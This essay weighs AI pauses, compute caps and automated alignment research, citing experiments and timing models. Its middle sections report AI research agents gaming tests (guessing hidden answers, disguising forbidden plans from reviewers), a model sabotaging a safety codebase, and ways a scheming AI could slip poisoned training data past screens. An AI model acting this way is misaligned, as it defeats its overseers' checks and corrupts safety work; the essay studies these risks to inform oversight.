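Someone who believes alignment needs a new theory would want to see successful predictions. Before training a model, researchers could write down which goals it will acquire and how it will act in unfamiliar situations, then compare these predictions with what it does. If they were repeatedly right about models much stronger than any they had studied, that would be good grounds for the kind of confidence Lifland has in mind. Even several years without a serious incident would be weak evidence if researchers could explain misbehavior only after it happened.

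Developers have an interest in announcing success, so someone else has to judge whether they have reached a milestone. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models. Lifland and colleagues would leave the judgment to outside risk assessors. Barnett's objection applies to the wording of any such rule, because a milestone that requires proof of safety could turn a two-year pause into a permanent ban.

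## How much of the research could AI systems do, and could it be trusted?

The amount of safety research that can be done in a year or two increasingly depends on AI systems. Automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI, could do years of work in a few months. But the same systems can also do capability research, which makes safeguards fail sooner.

### Ten times faster on both sides

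Suppose a safeguard will fail at a level of capability that is 12 months away at today's pace. AI assistance then makes safety research s times as fast and capability research c times as fast. The window shrinks from its original length W₀ to W₀/c, but each month in it contains s times as much research, so the useful research time is

$$U = W_0\,\frac{s}{c}$$

Only the ratio of the two speeds matters.

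| | Capability research | Safety research | Window | Useful research time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1× | 1× | 12 months | 12 months |
| AI speeds up capability research only | 10× | 1× | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| AI speeds up both | 10× | 10× | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| AI speeds up both, with a compute cap | 3.3× | 10× | 3.6 months | 36 months |

If AI makes both alignment and capability research ten times as fast, alignment researchers learn ten times as much each month, but the system they have to be ready for arrives ten times as soon, so they are no better off than before. If AI speeds up only capability research tenfold, they get about a tenth as much done before that system arrives. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls this case "a recipe for disaster" unless alignment turns out to need very little work.

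The last row adds a compute cap that slows capability research to a third of its automated pace, roughly what a 15% cap might do at first. The cap lengthens the window by only 2.4 months but adds 24 months of useful research time. At today's pace, gaining that much research would take a 24-month delay. A country with a six-month lead can delay by 2.4 months and stay ahead, but not by 24. Automation could therefore make a short window far more valuable, provided that something slows capability research.

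The work that people still do may limit how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose 20% of the research, such as choosing what to study and checking the results, still happens at human speed, while AI does the other 80% ten times as fast. Safety research overall then goes about 3.6 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). If capability research still goes ten times as fast, the useful research time falls from 12 months to 4.3. The cap would bring it back to about 13.

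Faster capability research doesn't shorten a window that ends on a fixed date. If research ran at ten times today's speed, a three-year law would give researchers the equivalent of 30 years at today's pace. But AI systems would also be far more capable by the time the law expired, so researchers would have a harder problem to solve.

### How much AI systems already do

Most published statistics cover AI research in general. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and people supervised the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly.

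The share of research that AI does is different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as ever, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability progress has roughly doubled suggests that AI also helps considerably with the work that people lead. But outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

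Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI labor a doubling would take. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability progress also depends on computing power, which extra labor doesn't increase, and faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for both, Cotra guesses that AI must be multiplying research labor about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company. The guess is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

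Safety research might gain more than capability research from the same labor because its experiments often need much less computing power, as Carlsmith points out. If labor and computing power matter equally, ten times the labor makes research √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If progress instead varies with labor to the power 0.8, research goes about 6.3 times as fast. This advantage would shrink if alignment researchers had to experiment with pretraining, which takes a lot of chips, or if companies gave most of the AI labor to capability teams. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of s.

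For now, people direct most of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also do alignment research.

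AI systems are getting better at judging what to do next in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

### What AI agents have done in alignment research

Two experiments from 2026 let AI agents run alignment projects from the first idea to the final result. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered,

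$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where P is the trained student's performance, P_weak is the teacher's, and P_strong is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the weak teaching cost it nothing.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported on AI agents that tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, they read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again.

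| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human baseline | Two researchers tuned four known methods for seven days and reached a score of 0.23 | 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each |
| Result | 0.97 after five days | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average |
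| Cost | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour | About $4 per agent-hour to run the model, against $150 an hour for a researcher |
| Human role | Chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different starting direction | Chose the faults, validated the tests and set the rules |

The first result is striking, but the agents put in 800 hours, while the two people, working eight-hour days for a week, put in about 110. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another successful method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the score improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't set the method up well enough. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started from.

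The second comparison also favors the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without failing a check on the model's general abilities. That check was rather coarse. The agents' winning methods passed it even though they made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

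Even so, the methods worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were more than tricks for raising a score. If all five agents ran the whole time, beating the best human idea cost about $130 in AI labor, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The training chips cost extra. The main limit, as the title of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) indicates, is that someone must first have described the fault and built a test for it.

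The studies seem to disagree about how much the agents need people. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help the agents in the August experiment, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in October, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because the August agents had benchmarks to improve on, while *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new ones. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing the measurements. If they are right, deciding what counts as success will be the part of safety research that still goes at human speed.

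### Which research can people check?

Carlsmith wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP" (short for "minimum viable product"), an AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is a better first target than aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this more modest system, and would then have fast, plentiful expert help with the remaining research. This approach might work even if people could never solve the whole problem themselves. They could still supervise the research, for example by reviewing it as it appears and stepping in when something looks wrong.

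His first condition for success is evaluation, since developers can't train or trust an AI system to do research unless they can tell good work from bad. He distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. Some research has a clear metric to improve, as in the August experiment, and capability research has many such metrics. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science. For example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, then test which auditing methods reveal it. They have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments.

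Conceptual research deals with questions that no experiment or proof can settle in time, such as what dangers future models might pose that current ones don't, or whether a safety case has overlooked a way for the system to fail. People can only think and argue about such questions, and their record here is much weaker than in science. Carlsmith finds current AI systems decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. But people may not be able to tell a correct argument from a merely persuasive one.

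He thinks both kinds of work are necessary, but is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach the alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. Automated empirical research could also improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

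Another approach is to study how an AI system's behavior carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results are some evidence that it will do well on level 3. This inference fails if the model behaves well only when it predicts that someone will check its work.

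Protection against scheming is therefore the second condition. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and checking the finished work might not reveal what it held back. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems capable of such research may not be schemers, or developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming. If neither holds, developers could use a scheming system under strict control and accept only work they can check very thoroughly. He finds this option scary and would use it only temporarily. Strict control suits empirical work better, because people can check such work more reliably.

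The third condition is having enough resources, meaning time, chips, staff, expert examples to train on and a lot of tedious engineering. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith considers a shortage of these resources an extremely serious way for automation to fail and has no clever solution. He wants capability restraint even if automation succeeds, because rushing all this work during a fast takeoff would be extremely dangerous.

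### Results that look right

An AI researcher can produce misleading work without having hidden goals. In the April experiment, some agents found ways to get the right labels without solving the problem. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often correct, and they ran programs to see which ones worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they blocked them, the agents found new ones.

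The August experiment had stricter rules, and a review by AI models confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases the agent reran the same model to try for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Other AI agents may not be much help in finding such problems, because the tests in *Aligning Autoresearch* show that current research agents are poor at locating the cheating in a piece of research.

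Undetected mistakes matter more in safety research than in capability research, because a critical mistake in the safety case for a dangerous system may leave no one able to try again. If a capability experiment goes wrong, the company wastes a training run but can repeat the experiment.

One reply is that good experimental practice catches many errors and much cheating. The August agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, and the operating system blocked their access to the final test data. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every discovery on entirely new data. Carlsmith adds that errors and cheating slow down capability research too, so companies have commercial reasons to find solutions. But the solutions may come first for work with a clear score, which would help capability research more than safety research. Chen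 and colleagues limit their claims to such work. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automation is dangerous where fallible human judgment is the only check on errors.

### Deliberate sabotage

There is already some evidence that models can work against safety research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers had it help with a real safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

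Auditors can't yet reliably catch sabotage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* summarizes a study of 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research, in which the best AI auditor scored 0.77. An auditor with that score rates a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI assistance did slightly worse.

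A scheming AI could also commit sabotage through training data. Suppose it writes data to align the next model, and developers screen that data for anything harmful. If the AI can try again after each rejection, it might eventually find data that passes the screen but makes the next model misaligned.

Limiting the number of attempts is one defense against cheating, but the limit may have to be severe. In the April experiment, a cap on submissions suppressed cheating only when it allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Developers can test the trained model as well as the data, but a model may pass because it recognizes the tests.

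Repeated sabotage is easier to catch than a single attempt. If auditors have an independent 30% chance of detecting each attempt, they will catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. They could then stop using the system and recheck its earlier work. This offers little protection if a single success is enough to do the damage, for instance if one bad dataset corrupts the next model. The 97% figure also assumes that the auditors don't make the same mistake each time.

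### A thousand copies of one researcher

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but they may share the same blind spots. Suppose n copies each estimate the danger of a new model, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent researchers, and with 0.5 they are worth two. More copies hardly help after that, so adding them can speed up the research without making its conclusions much more reliable.

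AI systems doing research tend to produce similar ideas. When the April agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches. In the August experiment, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, so as a reviewer it may have accepted the same tricks it used as a researcher.

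*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* also describes a study in which organizations of AI agents did better at business goals than a single agent of the same model but behaved less ethically. The study attributes the less ethical behavior to a diffusion of responsibility, much as in human organizations.

Developers can take steps to reduce shared errors. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the April team's ideas varied and led to better results. Chen and colleagues got more original methods by using an AI judge to reject those that weren't novel enough. In a separate behavioral audit, one of these methods did much better than the usual approach and another did worse. Having people, or another developer's model, check the most important results should help more, because they are less likely to share the original researcher's mistakes. Agreement isn't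 always a bad sign, since the range of ideas in the August experiment had no clear relation to how well the agents did.

### Safety findings that also speed up capability

Many discoveries from automated alignment research would also help companies build stronger AI. For example, a good method for training a strong model with a weak teacher would help them teach their models skills that people can't easily grade. By the formula for useful research time, such a discovery is harmful only if it speeds up capability research more than safety research. A finding that makes safety research 50% faster and capability research 10% faster raises s/c by 36%. A better general-purpose AI researcher might speed up both equally, which would add no useful research time and leave society fewer months to adapt.

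Carlsmith has two main replies to this worry. First, safety researchers can concentrate on using AI labor once it exists, without making it arrive any sooner. Second, companies already spend so much on capability research that safety work probably adds little by comparison, and the benefits of safety work can easily outweigh that addition.

The second reply is stronger today than it would be under strict pacing. Under the split of computing power that Lifland and colleagues proposed, safety research would, by their assumption, account for half of what still drove capability progress. The policy could still be well worth adopting, but a regulator would have to include this spillover when estimating the delay.

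### Trusting each system to check the next

The bootstrapping argument is that people can extend trust from AI systems they can check to systems they can't. People first establish that one system is trustworthy. It then helps them train and test a slightly stronger system, one it can still understand. Once they trust the stronger system, it helps with the next one. If this works at every step, nobody has to judge a superintelligence with human abilities alone. Wen and colleagues think that a general solution to their weak-teacher problem would make bootstrapping possible for research that has no clear score.

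Chen and colleagues tested a single step of this kind. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioral audit. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

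That is an encouraging result for one small step, although the audit covered only known kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, each new generation of models would have to go through alignment training again after gaining new abilities, when it might be harder to correct.

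A chain of AI systems in which each approves the next could fail at the first system. If that system only appears trustworthy, it can approve a successor with the same hidden flaw, and every later approval then rests on a mistake. Human checks are most effective at this stage, while the systems are still weak enough to understand, so it makes sense to spend a large part of any extra time on checking the first system.

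Small errors could also grow along the way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports the company's warning that occasional misbehavior could build up from one generation to the next, while people understood it less and less, until they could no longer control the systems. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose the rate of serious misbehavior starts at m₀, each generation would multiply it by g if nobody intervened, and auditors remove a fraction d of it each time. After n generations the rate is

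$$m_n = m_0\,\left[g(1-d)\right]^n$$

Suppose the rate of misbehavior starts at 0.1% and would double with each generation without auditing. If auditors remove 60% of the misbehavior in each generation, the rate falls to about 0.01% after ten generations. If they remove only 30%, it rises to almost 3%. At 50%, the rate stays constant because the auditors remove exactly what each generation adds. Nobody has measured how fast misbehavior would grow (g) or what share auditors would remove (d), and d will probably fall if stronger systems are harder to audit.

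The chain could fail for lack of time, even if each step would work given enough time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the last quarter of the capability scale takes about one month at full speed. If each new generation covers a twentieth of the scale, five generations arrive in that month, or one every six days. Sonnet 5's work took two and a half days, so there would be little time left to check the result. Slowing development to a sixth of its pace would allow about 36 days per generation.

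Later steps may also need longer tests. Chen and colleagues could try so many ideas because each training run took half an hour and the tests already existed. They expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. In that case s/c would fall as AI systems became stronger, and bootstrapping would need more restraint at each step.

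## Is a month worth more early or late?

At full speed, the last steps of the takeoff period leave only days to check each new AI system, which seems a good reason to save any delay for the end. But a country can probably delay for only a limited time, perhaps the 12 months China would need to catch up if the US halted, and it could easily wait too long to use that time.

A delay may be worth more early because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows, and researchers gain it while the existing models are still fairly safe to operate. It may be worth more late because researchers have better models to study and work with, and what they learn has less time to become obsolete before the most dangerous systems arrive.

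People also mean different things by "early". Gan's calculations start at the Automated Coder milestone, so Gan's earliest pause would seem late to someone who wants to stop today. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin around then, but they disagree among themselves about whether it should begin now.

### Ord on work against a distant danger

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when a given amount of work does the most good. The main reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different part of the problem mattered more or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

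Four considerations favor working early. A change of course achieves more the sooner it happens. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Recruits bring in more recruits, so a movement can grow exponentially for a while. Some research has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in sequence, a point Soares later stressed. Ord was least certain about this last one, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead was enough.

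Ord concluded that people should begin with strategy, training and movement building, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He guessed that research on specific risks might be less than a tenth as valuable in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable. He allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is real.

Ord's advice depended on how far away human-level AI was. Ord cited surveys of experts whose median dates for it were 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one extra recruit becomes about 15 people over 15 years, but only 1.4 over two. With the Automated Coder perhaps a year or a few years away, Ord's reasoning now favors direct research much more than it did in 2014. The nearsightedness argument now depends only on whether today's models resemble the dangerous ones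 closely enough to learn from.

### Bostrom's safety windfall

Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system. His multiphase model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides the future at the point when developers could first deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately does not define precisely.

| Phase | What researchers can do | Safety progress | Length |
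|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study weaker systems and develop theory | Moderate | Until AGI exists |
| 2a | Test and reshape the actual system before full deployment | Very rapid | Weeks to months |
| 2b | Continue with the system's help, after the easiest improvements | Fast | About a year |
| 2c | Work on the harder problems that remain | About as in phase 1 | Several years |
| 2d | Do fundamental research | Very slow | Indefinite |

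If p₀ is the chance that launching the system today would cause a catastrophe, the chance at a later launch is

$$p = p_0\,e^{-\sum_k r_k\,\Delta t_k}$$

where Δtₖ is the time spent in phase k and rₖ is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk in that phase. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work lowers it by 10% a year in phase 1, an extra year there brings it down to 45%. If the rate in phase 2a is 90% a year, three months there bring it down to 28%. I made up these rates for the example, and Bostrom's own rates are also assumptions, so the model doesn't provide evidence that the windfall exists.

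Bostrom usually finds that, with a windfall, the best policy is to pause for some months or a few years after AGI becomes available. It can also be worth speeding up phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

Two assumptions make a late pause look good in this model. The first is that the catastrophe happens at launch, after the pause, so all of the danger from AI is still ahead when the pause begins. The second is that the finished system is harmless during the pause. Bostrom does test a version in which the ordinary death rate doubles at that stage, to one in 20 a year, and the best pauses become only a little shorter. But that rate is a hazard of about 0.004 a month, while operating the final model in Gan's scenario carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, more than 140 times as much. A pause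 at Bostrom's preferred moment therefore requires control that works on the most capable system anyone has built.

### Moving a pause through the takeoff period

Gan compares pauses at different dates within the 18-month takeoff period. The table shows the value of a month at several dates, calculated using Gan's formula with the usual share of computing power for safety research. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

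| Month when the pause starts | Hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard added by a month of waiting | Value of a month | Risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

A month's value falls by only a quarter over the first year, then drops to zero at month 15.9 and turns negative. By then the model is dangerous to operate, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value stays positive until month 16.7 if safety research also gets the chips that capability research gives up, but only until month 14.8 if all the chips serve customers.

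These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never become obsolete. These assumptions favor an early pause, so Gan relaxes both in the case of a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the freed chips.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives the takeoff period | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
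|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

If knowledge lasts, better models aren't a reason to wait, even if they eventually make research three times as productive, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk throughout. If knowledge fades but models don't improve, the best date moves by two months, with practically no benefit. Waiting helps noticeably only when models improve and knowledge fades, and then it lowers the risk by a further 3.1 points.

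Even in this last case, the exact start date matters little for more than a year. A pause starting at month 13.5 still lowers the risk by 43.2 points, but the benefit then falls quickly. By my calculation with Gan's formula, it is about 35 points at month 15, 25 at month 16 and less than 8 at month 17. A planner can gain three points by waiting for the best date but lose about 40 by waiting too long.

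Gan's comparison also favors early pauses because it assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues, knowledge gained near the end of that period can still prevent a lot of harm, so a late delay becomes more valuable. Gan and Bostrom therefore disagree less about research than about when the danger comes and how safely people can hold a powerful system in the meantime.

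### Missing the moment

Capability grows fastest at the end, so starting a pause even slightly late can raise the risk substantially. In Gan's scenario, 12 months of delay would lower the risk from 75% to 67% if companies stopped in month 15, as the government planned, but would raise it to 90% if they didn't stop until month 17.

The essay *AI pause the case for ASAP*, published online in mid-2026, argues that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment when stopping becomes important. It also argues that people are unlikely to recognize that moment, since they already can't tell how dangerous the newest models are. Readers disagreed about how quickly a stop could take effect. Some thought the US government could halt the main domestic companies very quickly and settle the details later. Another expected an international pause to begin two years after the negotiations, a delay longer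 than Gan's entire takeoff period.

Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing down late in takeoff, but they warn that a plan to wait for the Automated Coder might never be carried out. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that the Automated Coder had arrived.

People also disagree about whether an early pause makes a later one more likely. The essay argues that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and Lifland and colleagues expect early pacing to set a precedent and build practical experience. Bostrom worries that people might instead decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to support one when it would help. Readers of the essay brought up the Covid restrictions, which left useful scientific knowledge but also organized opposition. One reader put the odds that an early pause helps a later one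 at about even. I think that is reasonable for a full pause. A small trial of compute caps or auditing should provoke less opposition, and officials would still learn how to run them.

A risk ceiling can make the timing even tighter. Gan tests a ceiling of 0.15 a month in the case where research becomes more productive and knowledge fades. A 12-month pause keeps the hazard below that ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, so the regulator would have a little over two months to act. With an earlier start, too much knowledge would fade before the final models arrived, and a later pause would begin after the company had already broken the ceiling.

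### The benefits that arrive later

Waiting postpones whatever good advanced AI would do, including any lives it would save and any protection it could give against other threats. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) treats the choice of when to deploy such systems as a trade-off between the danger of doing so and the protection they would give against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and malicious AI.

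Bostrom's basic timing model gives a rule for when waiting stops being worthwhile for people alive today. Let p be the current risk of launching, r the yearly rate at which safety work lowers it, m₀ the ordinary death rate (0.025 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007). Another short wait increases life expectancy as long as

$$p\,(r + m_0) > m_0 - m_1$$

At a risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 2% a year. At a risk of 20%, the risk has to fall by more than 9% a year, and at 5%, by more than 37%. The required reduction is smaller if the medical benefits are smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, waiting at a 5% risk would be worthwhile if the risk fell by more than about 13% a year.

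The rule is based only on current progress, so following it can mean launching just before progress jumps. It also averages over everyone, although old and sick people have more to lose from waiting than young and healthy ones. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people's interests is the correct standpoint.

A pause postpones the largest benefits less if it starts early. A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period delays the end of that period by only 5.2 months, because the company catches up. By Gan's formula, the same pause starting at month 15 delays the end by about 10.6 months, roughly twice as long, because the company has less of the path left in which to catch up.

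On the other hand, an early pause leaves customers with weaker models for the whole year than a late one would. The loss from pausing early may be modest at first. In a conversation Reed summarizes, the guest argues that society has barely begun to use existing models and could spend years learning to use them better, even if the training of new ones stopped.

### Could a halt become permanent?

Some people oppose any halt because they fear it would never end. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen without anyone intending it. Decision-makers could postpone the launch a little each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge could be fairly young and healthy and have good personal reasons to wait, and decades later successors like them could make the same choice.

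The risk that a halt becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that uses its lead to pause can't stop AI development for long. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists among common objections the question of whether people are supposed to never build powerful AI and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Grace's definition of slowing down partly answers this objection, because it includes halting some kinds of work until people can be confident that they are safe. Such a halt would be permanent only for systems that could never be made safe. Grace also criticizes treating every force as either infinite or zero, which makes a delay that can't last forever seem worthless. Real delays are finite, and people can compare their benefits and drawbacks.

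Grace's examples of restraint support both sides. Early researchers in genetic engineering organized a moratorium, then ended it by adopting continuing guidelines. But US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about thirty years, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

By a rough calculation, the fear that a pause will become permanent is a weak objection for someone who expects a catastrophe but a serious one for someone who doesn't. Suppose a permanent halt would be as bad as a catastrophe, which is an extreme assumption because people would at least go on living as they do now. A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 60%, so it is worthwhile unless its chance of becoming permanent is above 58%. For the same pause at month 15, the limit is about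 25%. If the risk of catastrophe without a pause is only 5%, even the early pause stops being worthwhile once its chance of becoming permanent is above about 3%.

### Choosing without knowing the best date

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Delay should be timed with the same range in mind. Gan tested several rules in ten versions of the scenario that differ in how safety research works. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered the risk in every version. A 12-month pause of this kind lowered it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of a long waiting period, which causes most of its delay late, ranged from a 36-point reduction in risk to a 12-point increase.

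A decision-maker also doesn't have to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom considers a policy that responds to safety tests, launching sooner if a system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Such tests can show that a system is very dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. In his model, a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 80% or 10%, two passes in a row leave less than a 5% chance that its risk is 80%. If the two possible risks are instead 20% and 10%, two passes leave a 44% chance that its risk is 20%.

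The danger of operating the current model is the most important thing to watch in deciding when to start a pause. In Gan's scenario, this danger nearly triples between months 12 and 15 and more than triples again by month 17. Nobody can measure it directly, but serious incidents per month of use and the share of planted attacks that get past a monitor would show whether it was rising. If either rises quickly, the time for a useful pause may be running out.

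Two other measurements would show whether waiting has any advantage. Researchers could retest last year's safety methods on each new model to see how much of what they learned still applies. They could also record whether new models help them solve comparable safety problems faster. If old methods keep working, or research isn't speeding up, Gan's results give little reason to wait.

The trigger for a pause should also allow for the time companies take to stop. If they need three months, the order for a pause at the midpoint of Gan's capability scale has to come in month 12, when AI is only 30% of the way up the scale and still seems fairly safe to operate.

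## Is it better to buy time or to do safety research directly?

People who campaign for a pause or a compute cap could do safety research instead. The simplest way to compare the two is to treat research output as the rate of research multiplied by the time available. The same percentage increase in either then adds the same amount of research. For example, extending a 12-month window by one month adds as much as doing 8.3% more research each month.

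The amount of safety research done is the time available multiplied by the rate of research, so increasing either makes the other more valuable. Raising both by 10% raises output by 21%. Racing can reduce both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Competition also draws people and AI labor away from safety work. If a fifth of that labor leaves and the time is halved, the research done at each level falls to 40% of what it was.

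### Where the simple comparison fails

Matching one extra month in a 12-month window requires an 8.3% higher rate of research, which can take much more than 8.3% more researchers. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because they partly duplicate each other's work, it takes 17% more. For computing power, Gan's learning formula implies that a company would have to raise the share it uses for safety from 5% to 6.8%. Matching a second year would take a 45% share, and no share could match a third, because even using every chip for safety wouldn't triple the speed of learning. Ideas also get harder to find, but that happens whether the extra work comes from more people or more months.

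The case for buying time is even stronger when the work is sequential. Ten six-week experiments that must run one after another take 60 weeks, so they won't fit into a 52-week window however many people are hired, but they will fit if the window is two months longer.

When the rate of research progress is close to zero, direct research is better than buying time. If researchers progress at 2% of today's rate, a twelve-month window gives them about a week's worth of useful work, and an extra month adds less than a day. Finding an approach that raises the rate to 10% adds almost a month's worth.

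Delay can even do harm in that case. In Gan's model, slightly slowing capability research throughout the takeoff period lowers the risk only if safety research is at least 16.3% as productive as the fitted value, which means that an ordinary month of it removes about 1.4% of later hazard. This threshold is much higher than the one for a pause at the start, which is a fiftieth of the fitted value, because a slowdown spread over the whole period also adds time with dangerous models. More safety research, by contrast, lowers the risk if it is productive at all.

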